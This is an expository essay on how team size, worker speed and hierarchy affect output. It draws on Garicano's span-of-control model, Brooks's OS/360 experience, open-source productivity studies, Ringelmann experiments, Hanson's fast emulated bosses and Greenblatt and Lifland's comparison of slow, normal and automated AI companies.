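These figures assume that the manager can solve everything the workers pass up. The team needs ten more workers to double its output if only the manager is sped up, but the original eleven people can double it if everyone is.

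If workers speed up and managers don't, the firm needs fewer workers but just as many managers. A thousand ordinary workers ask 200 questions per unit of time and need 100 managers. A hundred workers who are ten times as fast also ask 200 questions per unit of time, so they still need 100 managers working at ordinary speed, one for each worker. The number of managers falls to ten only if the managers also work ten times as fast.

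Harder problems can go to a second level of managers. If the first level solves three-quarters of the questions it receives, 5% of all problems go further up, and each second-level manager can serve 40 workers, or four first-level managers. In general, the span at this level is the share of problems that enters the level below divided by the share that leaves it, here 0.2/0.05, provided that questions take equally long to answer at both levels. If questions became equally quicker to answer at both levels, each first-level manager could serve more workers, but each second-level manager would still serve four first-level managers.

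### When the manager is much faster than the workers

The formula assumes that a faster manager handles every part of a question faster, but a manager can't listen faster than the worker speaks. Suppose that half of the helping time is spent listening at the worker's pace. Doubling the manager's speed then reduces the time per question from 0.5 to 0.375 units and raises the span to 13 instead of 20. Even an infinitely fast manager could serve only 20 workers. Written questions largely avoid this limit, because the manager can read them at full speed once the worker has finished writing.

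Questions also arrive irregularly, so the queue for a manager with no free time would keep growing. Under the standard assumptions for a single queue, the average wait is r/(1−r) times the average helping time, where r is the share of the time the manager is busy. A manager with nine workers instead of ten is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is 4.5 units, long enough for a worker to handle four or five other problems. With five workers, the wait is only half a unit. If one manager who is twice as fast replaces two managers with nine workers each, that manager is also busy 90% of the time, but the average wait falls to 2.25 units.

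Speed may also change the share of problems that workers pass up to their manager. A worker at double speed could think about each problem for twice as long in the same wall-clock time. If that halved the share passed up from 0.2 to 0.1, an ordinary manager's span of control would rise to 20, whereas using the speed to take on more problems would reduce it to five. More thinking only helps if the worker knows enough to solve the problem eventually. Speed and knowledge are separate quantities in Garicano's model, and a fast worker who lacks the necessary knowledge just passes the problem up sooner.

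Easier communication has a similarly uncertain effect. Halving the helping time would double the span if workers kept solving the same share of problems. But workers have less reason to learn when asking is easy, and if they pass 40% of their problems to experts instead of 20%, the span returns to 10. This may be why Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found less autonomy in firms with better data networks.

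In Garicano's model, each problem arrives separately, and its solution affects no one else's work. The manager therefore spends no time on the conflicts between workers' tasks that worried Graicunas, so a span of 10 is an upper estimate for teams whose members depend on each other's work.

### AI as the worker and as the expert

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a model of this kind. In their model, AI turns computing power into agents that can do routine work or help the people who do it, and the effect on firms depends on how much the agents know. Basic AI takes over routine work and moves people towards specialised problem solving, which makes firms smaller, less productive and less decentralised. Advanced AI moves people towards routine work, which makes firms larger, more productive and more decentralised.

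When a firm consists of one expert and the workers that expert helps, the expert's span determines the firm's size, so spans should narrow with basic AI and widen with advanced AI. With basic AI, the most knowledgeable routine workers become experts. If the agents that replace them pass up 30% of their problems instead of 20%, Garicano's formula gives a fall in the expert's span from 10 to between six and seven. With advanced AI, some people who used to answer questions do routine work instead, and they need help less often than the previous workers did. These predictions concern changes in what agents know. Making an agent faster without teaching it anything would have the effects in the table above.

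There is little evidence yet to test it. Ewens and Giroud found that companies flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI, which could mean that AI helped employees solve more problems without asking for help. But their data end before firms made much use of AI agents that work on their own. They also found that pharmaceutical companies added levels after the Covid-19 pandemic, which would fit Garicano's model if the pandemic brought those companies more problems that their ordinary staff couldn't solve.

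## Adding programmers to a project: OS/360 and the open-source record

Garicano's workers each solve a separate problem, but programmers on the same project write parts that have to fit together. Brooks gives the best-known account of the effort this takes. He managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. At its peak the project employed more than 1,000 people, including programmers, writers, secretaries and machine operators. Brooks estimates in *The Mythical Man-Month* that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966.

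### Ten architects or 150 programmers

Early on, Brooks had to decide who would write the external specifications, the detailed description of what the system does for its users. The architecture manager had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 people and promised to finish on time, with the architects coordinating. He added that his staff would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager predicted that the larger group would also finish three months late and do the job worse.

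Brooks chose the larger group, and both predictions came true. He estimated that the resulting lack of a consistent design added a year to debugging. The 150 people took the same ten months that the ten architects would have needed, so the extra staff saved no time, and the work could have used up to 1,500 person-months instead of 100. If the ten architects had worked 1.4 times as fast, they would have met the original schedule.

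Brooks never saw what the ten architects would have produced, so the comparison relies on their manager's estimate. But he had little reason to exaggerate, because he was describing his own mistake, which he thought had cost millions of dollars. He also came to think that the 150 would not have been idle, because programmers can start designing tables, algorithms and tools from a rough idea of the specifications.

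### Why a late project gets later

Brooks points out that multiplying the number of people by the number of months gives a project's cost but not its progress. People and months are interchangeable only in jobs like reaping wheat, where workers don't need to communicate. On a software project, each newcomer needs training, someone has to divide the work again, and communication can grow as fast as the number of pairs of workers. Testing is also hard to share, because programmers often have to fix one bug before they can find the next. Brooks allowed half of a schedule for testing and a sixth for writing code. If nobody could divide the testing at all, extra people could at most halve the schedule.

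Brooks illustrates the problem with a job estimated at 12 person-months. Three people plan to finish it in four months, with a milestone at the end of each month, but they reach the first milestone only after two months. If only that first part was harder than expected, nine person-months of work remain. Finishing in the two months left would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two.

One of the original three spends a month training the newcomers while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work. Five trained people then need another 1.4 months, so the project finishes after 4.4 months, compared with five for the original three alone. If training were the only work the newcomers added, they would speed the project up, but not enough to meet the deadline. The manager would have to add four people instead of two to meet it.

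Brooks expects a worse result because some finished work is lost when five people take over a job planned for three, and because system testing takes longer. He doesn't quantify these losses, but he concludes that the product is as late as if the manager had added nobody. That would require losses of three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. Adding people makes the project even later only if the losses are larger than that.

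The outcome also depends on how much work remains when the newcomers arrive. The table shows how many months the project takes to finish after they arrive, using Brooks's assumptions about training.

| Person-months of work left | Original three | Three plus two newcomers, training only | Three plus two newcomers, training and three lost person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
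| 9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The last row is Brooks's more pessimistic case, in which the whole job takes twice as long as planned. In that case, two newcomers save more than a month even with the extra losses. Two newcomers added near the end of a project delay it even if only training takes up time. In every row the larger team uses at least three more person-months, because training takes three.

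Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed simulation of software development. In their model, adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later, and adding them early is safer. Abdel-Hamid's *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989) used this approach to simulate how managers had staffed an actual project. Such a simulation depends on its assumptions about training and communication, so it can show when Brooks's law would hold but not how often real projects meet those conditions.

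Brooks' law is that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification, but McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, reports that twenty years later Brooks still considered it the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth", meaning the roughest useful estimate. McConnell also cites a British study of projects that had overrun their schedule or budget by more than 30%, in which about half of the managers had tried to regain control by adding staff.

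### The surgical team

A small team of excellent programmers would waste less effort than a large team, but Brooks estimates that ten such programmers would have needed about ten years to build OS/360, and the product might have been obsolete before they finished. He cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. For his estimate, he divides 5,000 person-years of work by 10 × 7 × 7, assuming that the ten are seven times as productive as mediocre programmers and that easier communication makes them another seven times as productive.

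Brooks meant both factors of seven as upper limits. If they were right, the same ten people working 2.5 times as fast would have finished in the four years from 1963 to 1966. He had no way to get that speed, so he looked for a way to use many people without many designers.

He found it in a proposal by Harlan Mills, who compared a programming team to a team of surgeons. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and discusses the design with the surgeon. The other eight members support them. For example, a toolsmith builds software tools and a tester prepares test cases. Two ordinary programmers would split the program and have to negotiate over matters such as memory space. The surgeon and copilot avoid this because they share one program and the surgeon has the authority to settle disagreements.

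On a large project, Brooks would divide 200 people into 20 such teams, so that only the 20 surgeons need to coordinate their designs. This reduces the number of pairs who might have to coordinate from 19,900 to 190. A system architect would still have to design the whole system. Brooks's only evidence that this works was one small trial, which he says had phenomenally good results. Nobody else on a team can do the surgeon's thinking, so beyond a certain point the team can speed up only if the surgeon does.

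### Does output grow faster than an open-source team?

Open-source projects provide much more data than Brooks had, because they publish a record of every change. A developer adds changes in batches called commits, each with a name and a date. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, used these records to study 164 projects, the smallest with five contributors and the largest with more than a thousand. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits, R, with the number of developers active in the same five days, c. They found that

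R grows in proportion to c^β,

with an average β of about 4/3. Doubling the number of active developers therefore multiplied output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. For the Apache web server β was about 1.5, which means 2.8 times the output.

They offer two explanations. One is that commits trigger other commits, as when a developer fixes a colleague's bug or builds on a new feature. The other is that a few people contribute far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Their formula for this second effect predicts a β of about 1.1 for Apache, below the measured 1.5, so exceptional contributors can't fully explain the Apache result. Group size also may not have caused the extra output. A busy week, such as the one before a release, could bring in more developers and make each of them more active.

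Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) came to the opposite conclusion after studying 58 projects with at least 50 contributors each. They objected to counting commits because commits vary widely in size and may get smaller as a team grows. Instead, they measured how much text each commit changed, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the old version into the new one. They then compared weekly output per person with the number of people who had contributed during the previous 295 days. In all 58 projects, output per person fell as the team grew, so total output grew more slowly than the team.

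Both sides later suggested that their results differed because they had studied different projects. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette replied that their effect holds only up to about 30 to 50 developers, whereas Scholtes and colleagues had chosen larger projects. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by applying each method, with and without one correction, to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

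| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, including weak results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results clearly depended more on the method than on the projects. Sornette's method showed faster growth in nearly all of Scholtes's large projects, and Scholtes's method showed slower growth in most of Sornette's projects.

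Gut and Goldman identified a bias in each method. They could reproduce the results of Sornette and colleagues only by leaving out every 250-day stretch in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant at the 1% level. This tends to remove the stretches where output hardly rose with team size. Including them lowers β by about 15% on average, which would reduce a β of 4/3 to roughly 1.14. Doubling a team would then multiply output by about 2.2 instead of 2.5.

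The bias in Scholtes and colleagues' method probably comes from the start of each project. A founder who has worked privately for months may upload all the code in the first few days, and the method then counts those months of work as one week's output by a tiny team. Later, larger teams look unproductive by comparison. Leaving out the first 330 days reduces this effect, but in most projects output still grows more slowly than the team.

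With both corrections and all the projects pooled, Sornette's method finds faster growth in 85% of projects and Scholtes's in 37%. Part of the remaining gap may come from how each method defines a team. Someone who contributes once counts as a member for five days in one method and for 295 days in the other, so the second includes many people who are inactive at the time. Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of these periods. Counting commits instead of characters probably matters less, since Gote and colleagues found in a follow-up to Scholtes's work that the various measures of output are closely correlated.

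The same follow-up found slight gains from size in teams with fewer than 20 contributors and losses in larger ones. Murić and colleagues also found gains in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but the gains began to shrink once a team had more than ten members. Their most productive teams divided the work unequally. They measured this with an effective team size, which equals the actual size if everyone contributes equally and is smaller otherwise. If one person in a team of four does 85% of the work and the other three do 5% each, the effective size is 1.8. Gut and Goldman point out that such a team resembles Brooks's surgeon and assistants.

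Large teams may lose productivity because their members work on one another's code. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022) cites studies in which shared code ownership could explain this loss. When more developers edit the same files, each has more colleagues whose changes could conflict with their own. Gote and colleagues found lower productivity where developers made more of their edits to code someone else had written.

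None of this tests Brooks's law directly, because the projects had no common deadline and the studies didn't measure what happened when a manager added people to a late project. Changes to code are also a poor measure of useful work. Lavazza and colleagues used a better measure, function points, which count what a program does for its users. In data from industry, they mostly found no statistically reliable gain or loss from scale. Projects written in Java and Visual Basic showed gains, and projects in the older language PL/I showed losses.

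### Poor coordination and reduced effort

A large team can produce less per person because its members get in one another's way or because each of them tries less hard. The records of open-source projects can't easily separate these causes, but simpler experiments can. The French engineer Maximilian Ringelmann had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) reports that people pulled with 93% of their individual strength in pairs, 85% in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four pulling separately.

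Ingham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 male students in groups of six and an apparatus that kept their feet from slipping. Average strength fell to 91% in pairs, 82% in groups of three and 78% in groups of six. The differences among groups of three to six were not statistically significant.

They then tested 36 other students who only believed they were pulling in a group. Each student stood blindfolded at the front while assistants behind him swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of effort without pulling. None of the students became suspicious. They had no one to coordinate with, so any loss must have come from reduced effort. They pulled at 85% of their individual strength when they thought the group had three people and 86% when they thought it had six.

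Of the 22 percentage points lost in real groups of six, about 14 came from reduced effort and eight from poor coordination. In groups of three, about 15 points came from reduced effort and three from poor coordination. These figures are approximate because the two experiments used different students. Still, reduced effort accounted for most of the loss and did not increase after the third person.

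Bibb Latané and colleagues found larger losses in 1979, when they asked students to shout and clap as loudly as they could. Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing* reports that pairs produced 71% of their combined individual capacity and groups of six produced 40%. Latané's team also had people shout alone while believing that others were shouting with them. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that these imaginary groups produced more than real groups, but less than the sum of what people produced when they knew they were alone. Both reduced effort and poor coordination therefore contributed to the loss.

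In rope pulling and shouting, people can help one another only by adding their strength. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) tested 47 online teams of one to 32 members on crisis mapping, in which people sort reports of a disaster and place them on a map. People in teams made less effort than people working independently, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. But they collaborated more as the team grew, and the largest teams did better than the same number of independent workers. When a job allows people to help one another, collaboration can therefore more than make up for their reduced effort.

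### Which losses copies of a program would share

Psychologists usually explain reduced effort in groups by human motives, such as the feeling that nobody will notice one person's contribution. Copies of a program need not have these motives, but language models might, because they learn from human writing, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Either way, a firm can record what each copy did and identify its contribution.

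Copying can also remove most of the training time. A copy of an AI worker already familiar with the project has the same knowledge, so no colleague has to explain the project to it. A new copy of a general-purpose model must first read the code and the plans, though it can do so far faster than a person.

Adding copies of trained team members would still require dividing the work again. Suppose that Brooks's manager could add two copies and that dividing the work again still took three person-months. The five workers would have 12 person-months of work left, which would take them 2.4 months, so the project would end after 4.4 months instead of five. Meeting the four-month deadline would require three copies, provided that adding the third took no further working time.

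Copies also still need to communicate. Two copies start with the same knowledge, but once they work on different parts of a program, neither knows what the other has changed. Even with identical motivation and training, they can edit the same file in incompatible ways, just as two people can.

Identical copies also lose some advantages of a human team. A larger group of people is more likely to include an exceptional programmer, but every copy has the same ability as the original, apart from luck in individual attempts. A firm can avoid much of this disadvantage by copying its best worker, though it may still miss the benefit of members who know different things.

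If the original team works faster, no one new has to be trained and the work doesn't have to be divided again. Brooks's three programmers had nine person-months of work left and two months to finish it, so they would have needed to work 1.5 times as fast as normal. If a fifth of those nine person-months was time spent waiting for test runs, they would have needed to do the rest about 1.7 times as fast. If more than two-thirds was waiting, no increase in their speed would have been enough.

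## Hanson's fast boss and the smaller, faster firm

If Brooks's three programmers had been software, their manager could have run them faster without training anyone. Robin Hanson proposed that firms staffed by emulations speed up their top managers and leave the workers at their old speed. Some of his readers replied that a firm would do better to speed up everyone and have far fewer employees.

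### One boss in place of 21

*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), a talk on the economics of emulations, described a firm of 341 employees in which every four people have a boss, every four bosses have a boss, and so on to the top. The firm has 256 workers, 64 line bosses who manage them directly, and 21 higher managers on three levels (16, 4 and 1). Hanson thinks the top of such a firm becomes a bottleneck, where managers spend most of their time in meetings and still find it hard to coordinate everyone.

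Hanson would replace all 21 higher managers with one emulation that runs 21 times as fast. This boss does as much thinking in a day as the 21 did together, but "doesn't have to take meetings with himself as much". The 21 managers had 84 direct subordinates between them, and 20 of those were among the 21. The single boss therefore manages only the other 64, who are the line bosses. The firm also has three levels instead of five. If each step down preserves 90% of the boss's intentions, as in the earlier example of Williamson's model, the workers carry out 81% of what the boss wants instead of 66%.

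Twenty-one copies of the firm's best manager would not have the same effect as a single fast boss, who has everything in one memory. Hanson assumes that nobody can merge two copies once their experiences have diverged, so the copies would still have to hold meetings to tell one another what they had learned.

The line bosses speed up temporarily when they meet the boss, so the boss doesn't have to listen at their ordinary pace. At 21 times that pace, an hour-long conversation takes just under three minutes of wall-clock time, and the boss can see all 64 line bosses one by one in about three hours. If cost is proportional to speed, three minutes at high speed cost no more than an hour at ordinary speed. A meeting of all 64 with the boss would temporarily need about four times as much hardware as the whole firm normally uses.

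Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses* ("em" is his word for an emulation) suggests that each firm may have one very fast, rich and dominant boss who owns much of it. All the front-line managers might report to this boss, who might inspect their emotions during meetings.

With the fast boss, managers still use a quarter of the firm's running time, exactly as they did before. The boss accounts for 6%, or 21 of 341 units, where one unit is the running time of one emulation at ordinary speed, and the line bosses account for another 19%. A commenter in *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong about a similar talk, objected that the boss still takes up 25%, but that figure is the share for all managers combined.

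### Why some emulations would run faster than others

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of its thinking costs about the same at any speed, and firms choose speeds for other reasons. An emulation that controls a small, quick machine needs quick reactions, while one that steers a supertanker can be slow. Emulations that deal with humans run at human speed. Two groups racing to finish the same software run as fast as they can. An emulation on a break also runs fast, so that it can have a whole day off and return to work two minutes later.

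Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that fast emulations can coordinate more tasks, while slow ones can do fewer tasks better. For the same money, a firm can run one fast mind that handles many tasks or several slow minds that each concentrate on a few. The fast mind is more useful when the tasks affect one another, because it knows about all of them. Hanson therefore expects managers and programmers to run fast, and managers to have wider spans of control than they do today.

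The typical worker in the book is also fast, at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, so a slower worker's job would change before their career ended. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career takes 18 days. The "ordinary speed" of the 256 workers could therefore be 1,000 times that of a human, with the boss at 21,000 times.

Fast minds need to be near one another to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. A person's fastest reaction takes about a tenth of a second, and in that time light can travel 15,000 kilometres and back, so two people can be up to 15,000 kilometres apart. For faster minds the distance shrinks in proportion, to about 1,000 kilometres at 16 times human speed and 15 kilometres at 1,000 times. Fast emulations therefore compete for expensive sites near city centres, which is a reason to run no faster than the job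 requires.

Some bosses may run fast for worse reasons than coordination. In the talk, Hanson predicts that fast emulations will have high status and tend to win arguments, and his book lists overly fast emulations among the likely market failures. Even if most bosses in such a world ran much faster than their staff, some of that speed might not improve coordination.

### Can one boss supervise 64 people?

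Hanson gives the fast boss 64 direct subordinates but doesn't work out whether 21 times the speed is enough to supervise them. The test below, which is not his, assumes that a manager at ordinary speed can supervise at most four subordinates, the span in his example, and that a manager who is 21 times as fast can handle 21 times the load. Whether that is enough for 64 subordinates depends on how the load grows with their number.

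| How the load grows | Load with four subordinates | Most subordinates at 21 times the speed | Speed needed for 64 subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 4 | 84 | 16 |
| With the number of pairs | 6 | 16 | 336 |
| By Graicunas's formula | 44 | 7 | about 10¹⁹ |

If the boss's load is proportional to the number of line bosses, the boss has time to spare. If it grows with the number of pairs among them, the boss can supervise only 16, and the firm has to put back a level of managers. Under Graicunas's formula, the extra speed allows only three more subordinates.

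Graicunas's formula fits the evidence on human managers badly, so the realistic options are the first two rows or something between them. In the earlier illustration, each subordinate needs two hours of a manager's week, and each pair whose work collides needs another half hour. On those figures, the boss could supervise 64 line bosses if no more than about 4% of the pairs collided (85 of 2,016).

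That calculation spreads the collisions evenly over the firm, whereas a sensible firm puts people whose work collides under the same manager. In the original firm, the 64 line bosses formed 16 groups of four, with only 96 pairs inside the groups. Higher managers dealt with conflicts between groups, usually without looking into every pair. The fast boss can keep these groups and do the 21 old jobs in turn, spending an hour on each. In principle, the boss can coordinate the firm at least as well as the 21 managers did. Even at 21 times the speed, the boss can't attend closely to all 2,016 pairs, but the old managers didn't do so either.

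Memory may be the harder problem, because one brain has to keep track of what 21 brains used to know, and running it faster doesn't enlarge it. The boss also experiences much more time than the staff. If each line boss reports once a week, the boss has only about three of these meetings per week of its own time, but waits nearly five months to see the same person again. It would need good notes or have to slow down between meetings.

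Distance limits how far a firm can extend the arrangement. A firm with 10,000 workers in teams of four has 2,500 line bosses. Even if the load on their boss grows only in proportion to their number, that boss must run 625 times as fast as they do. Everyone who meets the boss must then be within about 24 kilometres if the workers run at human speed, or 24 metres if they run at 1,000 times human speed. *Fast Em Bosses* therefore predicts that top speeds will fall as firms and cities spread out.

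### Sixteen workers instead of 256

A commenter on LessWrong asked why Hanson would speed up only the boss. A firm with 16 workers, four line bosses and one chief, all running 16 times as fast, would do the same amount of work in the same time.

| | Original firm | Fast-boss firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 256 | 256 | 16 at 16 times the speed |
| Line bosses | 64 | 64 | 4 at 16 times the speed |
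| Higher managers | 21 | 1 at 21 times the speed | 1 at 16 times the speed |
| Running time in units | 341 | 341 | 336 |
| Minds to store | 341 | 321 | 21 |
| Possible pairs | 57,970 | 51,360 | 210 |
| Levels | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| People who report to the top | 4 | 64 | 4 |

The two firms need almost the same running time. They differ by five units only because Hanson's boss runs at 21 times the speed, and if 16 times is enough, both firms use 336 units. They also have the same number of levels. But the chief of the small firm has only four subordinates, who think as fast as the chief does. This span is manageable under all three assumptions about load, and nobody has to wait five subjective months between meetings.

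In the thread, one defender of the fast boss thought the small firm would have more coordination failures, but slightly misread the example, imagining a boss who supervised the 256 workers directly. Another commenter argued that the difficulty of oversight grows much faster than the number of people supervised, while running a manager faster helps only in proportion to the speed. On that view, the firm should prefer a few very productive workers.

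The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but counting possible pairs overstates its size. The fast-boss firm has 245 times as many possible pairs as the small firm but only 16 times as many reporting lines, 320 compared with 20. Most of its workers deal mainly with their three teammates and their line boss. The small firm's more certain advantage is that each worker does a larger part of the job, so one fast worker already knows many of the things that 16 slow workers would have to tell one another.

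The same reasoning favours even smaller firms. At 64 times the speed, four workers and a boss need 320 units. At 256 times, one emulation does all the work without managers and needs 256 units, a quarter less than the original firm. Hanson accepts this for some work. He suggests that one very fast emulation, or a small team of them, might spend a whole subjective lifetime on one large piece of software. He also expects that within a few subjective centuries a mind will become too inflexible to compete. An emulation at 256 times human speed would reach that point in a year or two, and the firm would then need a successor who could take over all of the emulation's knowledge.

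Managers of people who use AI face a similar choice, except that they can't speed themselves up. In *Potential future*, Seibert (2026) compares three teams: 50 people who each do an ordinary amount of work, 50 who each do ten times as much, and ten who each do ten times as much. Seibert thinks the team of ten will appear in any case at small companies, especially young start-ups. It has 45 possible pairs of people, compared with 1,225 in a team of 50, but it produces twice as much as the first team, so its manager has twice as much to keep up with. The chief of the small emulated firm avoids this problem by running as fast as everyone else.

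### Reasons to keep the workers slow

The small firm spends less on storage because it has 300 fewer minds to store. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but around the same amount of memory. If storing a mind cost a tenth as much as running it at ordinary speed, the fast-boss firm would cost about 10% more than the small one.

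On Hanson's assumptions, however, the difference is negligible. He thinks cost is probably proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed. That can be true only if the memory for a mind costs less than about a millionth as much as running it at human speed, because otherwise memory would make up most of the cost of the slowest minds. Storing 300 extra minds would then cost less than a thousandth of one unit.

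The price of fast hardware could easily matter more. Without storage costs, the small firm is only five units cheaper, so it loses its advantage if fast hardware costs just 1.6% more per unit of thinking. If hardware cost grows with speed to the power of 1.1 instead of in proportion to speed, the small firm costs 27% more than the fast-boss firm, because all its employees need fast hardware, not just the boss.

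A commenter on LessWrong described a case in which this would happen. Firms might already run their workers at the highest speed that is cheap, say a million times human speed. Beyond that, cost would rise faster than speed, and a firm could afford the extra speed only for the boss. The commenter thought this would require a very particular price structure. It is still the clearest case for Hanson's arrangement, because speeding up the workers would no longer be a cheap alternative.

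Signal delay doesn't favour slow workers within the firm. If ordinary speed is human speed, the 21 members of the small firm can be up to 1,000 kilometres apart, while Hanson's line bosses have to be within about 700 kilometres of their boss because their meetings run at 21 times that speed. Distance does matter when workers need to talk to slower people or to people far away. One reply in *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101* points out that each task involves particular people, so having millions of others nearby doesn't help a fast worker.

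The critic suggested running fast most of the time and slowing down for distant conversations. How well this works depends on how much of the job those conversations take up. If they take a tenth of a worker's time at ordinary speed and can't be shortened, running everything else 16 times as fast makes the worker 6.4 times as productive. The firm then needs 40 workers instead of 16, still far fewer than the 256 it would need at ordinary speed. If the conversations take half the time, the firm needs 136 workers.

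Another reply was that most tasks are due at a particular time, and finishing much earlier brings little reward. This removes one reason to pay extra for speed, but it isn't a reason to prefer slow workers. A worker who is 16 times as fast can do 16 such tasks one after another and deliver them all on time. Slow workers have the advantage only if the tasks need attention at the same time, as when 16 customers all want to talk at once.

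The last difficulty is that 256 workers may have 256 different skills. A commenter gave the example of translating a book into 256 languages with translators who each know only one of them. Working faster doesn't enable a translator to work in another language, so 16 fast translators can't replace the 256. But the firm could store all 256 and run 16 at a time at 16 times the speed, each for a sixteenth of the day. If storage is cheap, this costs no more than running them all slowly. This suits translators, who can work separately, better than a design team, where a specialist may be switched off when a colleague has a question.

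### Do copies need managers?

A commenter in *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101* made the more radical objection that a firm of emulations would need no bosses. Because the firm could create workers for ten minutes and then end them, it could give each copy one task and have it return the result to whoever asked for it. Copies could do parallel tasks at the same time, and one worker could do the rest in sequence. The commenter concluded that such a firm would look more like a computer program than a pyramid.

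Two examples in Hanson's talk resemble this. In one, a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The jobs don't affect one another, so the copies need someone to hand out addresses but nobody to coordinate their work.

In the other example, a software developer designs the main modules of a large program and how they fit together, then splits into copies that each take a module. The copies design smaller modules and split again. After testing, most copies end at each stage, until only one is left, who remembers writing the whole system. If each copy splits into four at each of four stages, 256 copies do the work at the bottom, as in Hanson's firm. This is still a hierarchy, but the managers are earlier versions of the workers and have nothing to do while the work is under way.

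That works only as long as the original design doesn't need to change. If one copy finds that its module can't work as planned, the copies working on neighbouring modules may have to change theirs, and someone has to decide whose module changes. As with the copies added to Brooks's project, their shared memories don't include anything discovered since the split.

A reply in the thread gives an example in which this happens all the time. Fifty researchers work on related ways to improve how industrial robots recognise objects, and each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. As results come in, someone has to move resources between topics and decide which researchers should spend time explaining their work to others. Extra copies could work on more topics, but they would also produce more results for the others to hear about. The no-managers objection therefore holds for plumbing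 but not for research in which experiments depend on each other.

The example doesn't show that the firm needs 50 researchers. Five who ran ten times as fast would have far less to explain to one another, but they would spend more of their own time waiting for experiments. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour experiment lasts about six weeks for the researcher. A contributor to *Agent level parallelism*, another LessWrong discussion, expects this to slow research less than it seems, because many interesting experiments are short and a researcher can refine a theory or plan the next test in the meantime. That helps a researcher who has several questions to think about, but it helps much less when the next step depends entirely on the result.

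## The slow company and the automated company

AI companies face the choice between more researchers and faster ones on a much larger scale, because they may one day hand all of their research to software. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland asked how much faster AI would then improve. They started with the opposite case, a company with fewer and slower people than AI companies have today.

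### Three companies

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best in the field | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

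The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia makes, and an H100-year is the computing one H100 does in a year. The chip numbers look odd because the three companies have the same total computing but different working times. The companies therefore differ only in their labour.

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each of which does 50 years of human work in a calendar year. This 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some gain from better coordination and from passing easy tasks to weaker models, so each copy thinks at most 17 times as fast as a person.

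Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect automation to speed up progress at least 10 times, and their best guess is about 20 times. None of these numbers was measured. The argument tests whether someone's expectations for the two companies are consistent, since the worse they think SlowCorp would do compared with NormalCorp, the more they should expect automation to help.

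### What an extra researcher adds

AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has one-fifth as many. Greenblatt and Lifland made the two steps unequal because each extra researcher adds less as a company grows. They describe this loss with a parallelisation exponent, λ. Multiplying headcount by n multiplies effective research labour by n^λ, so an exponent of 1 means no loss. They use 0.7 for the step down to SlowCorp and 0.3 for the step up to AutomatedCorp. Since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2, the two steps change effective labour by about the same factor.

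The exponent goes back to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI in the form

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and A is the efficiency of AI algorithms so far. Jones allowed λ to be less than 1 because researchers who work at the same time may make the same discovery. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares this with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories can make twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because nobody needs two copies of the same design. The other exponent, β, covers a separate problem, that ideas become harder to find as technology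 advances.

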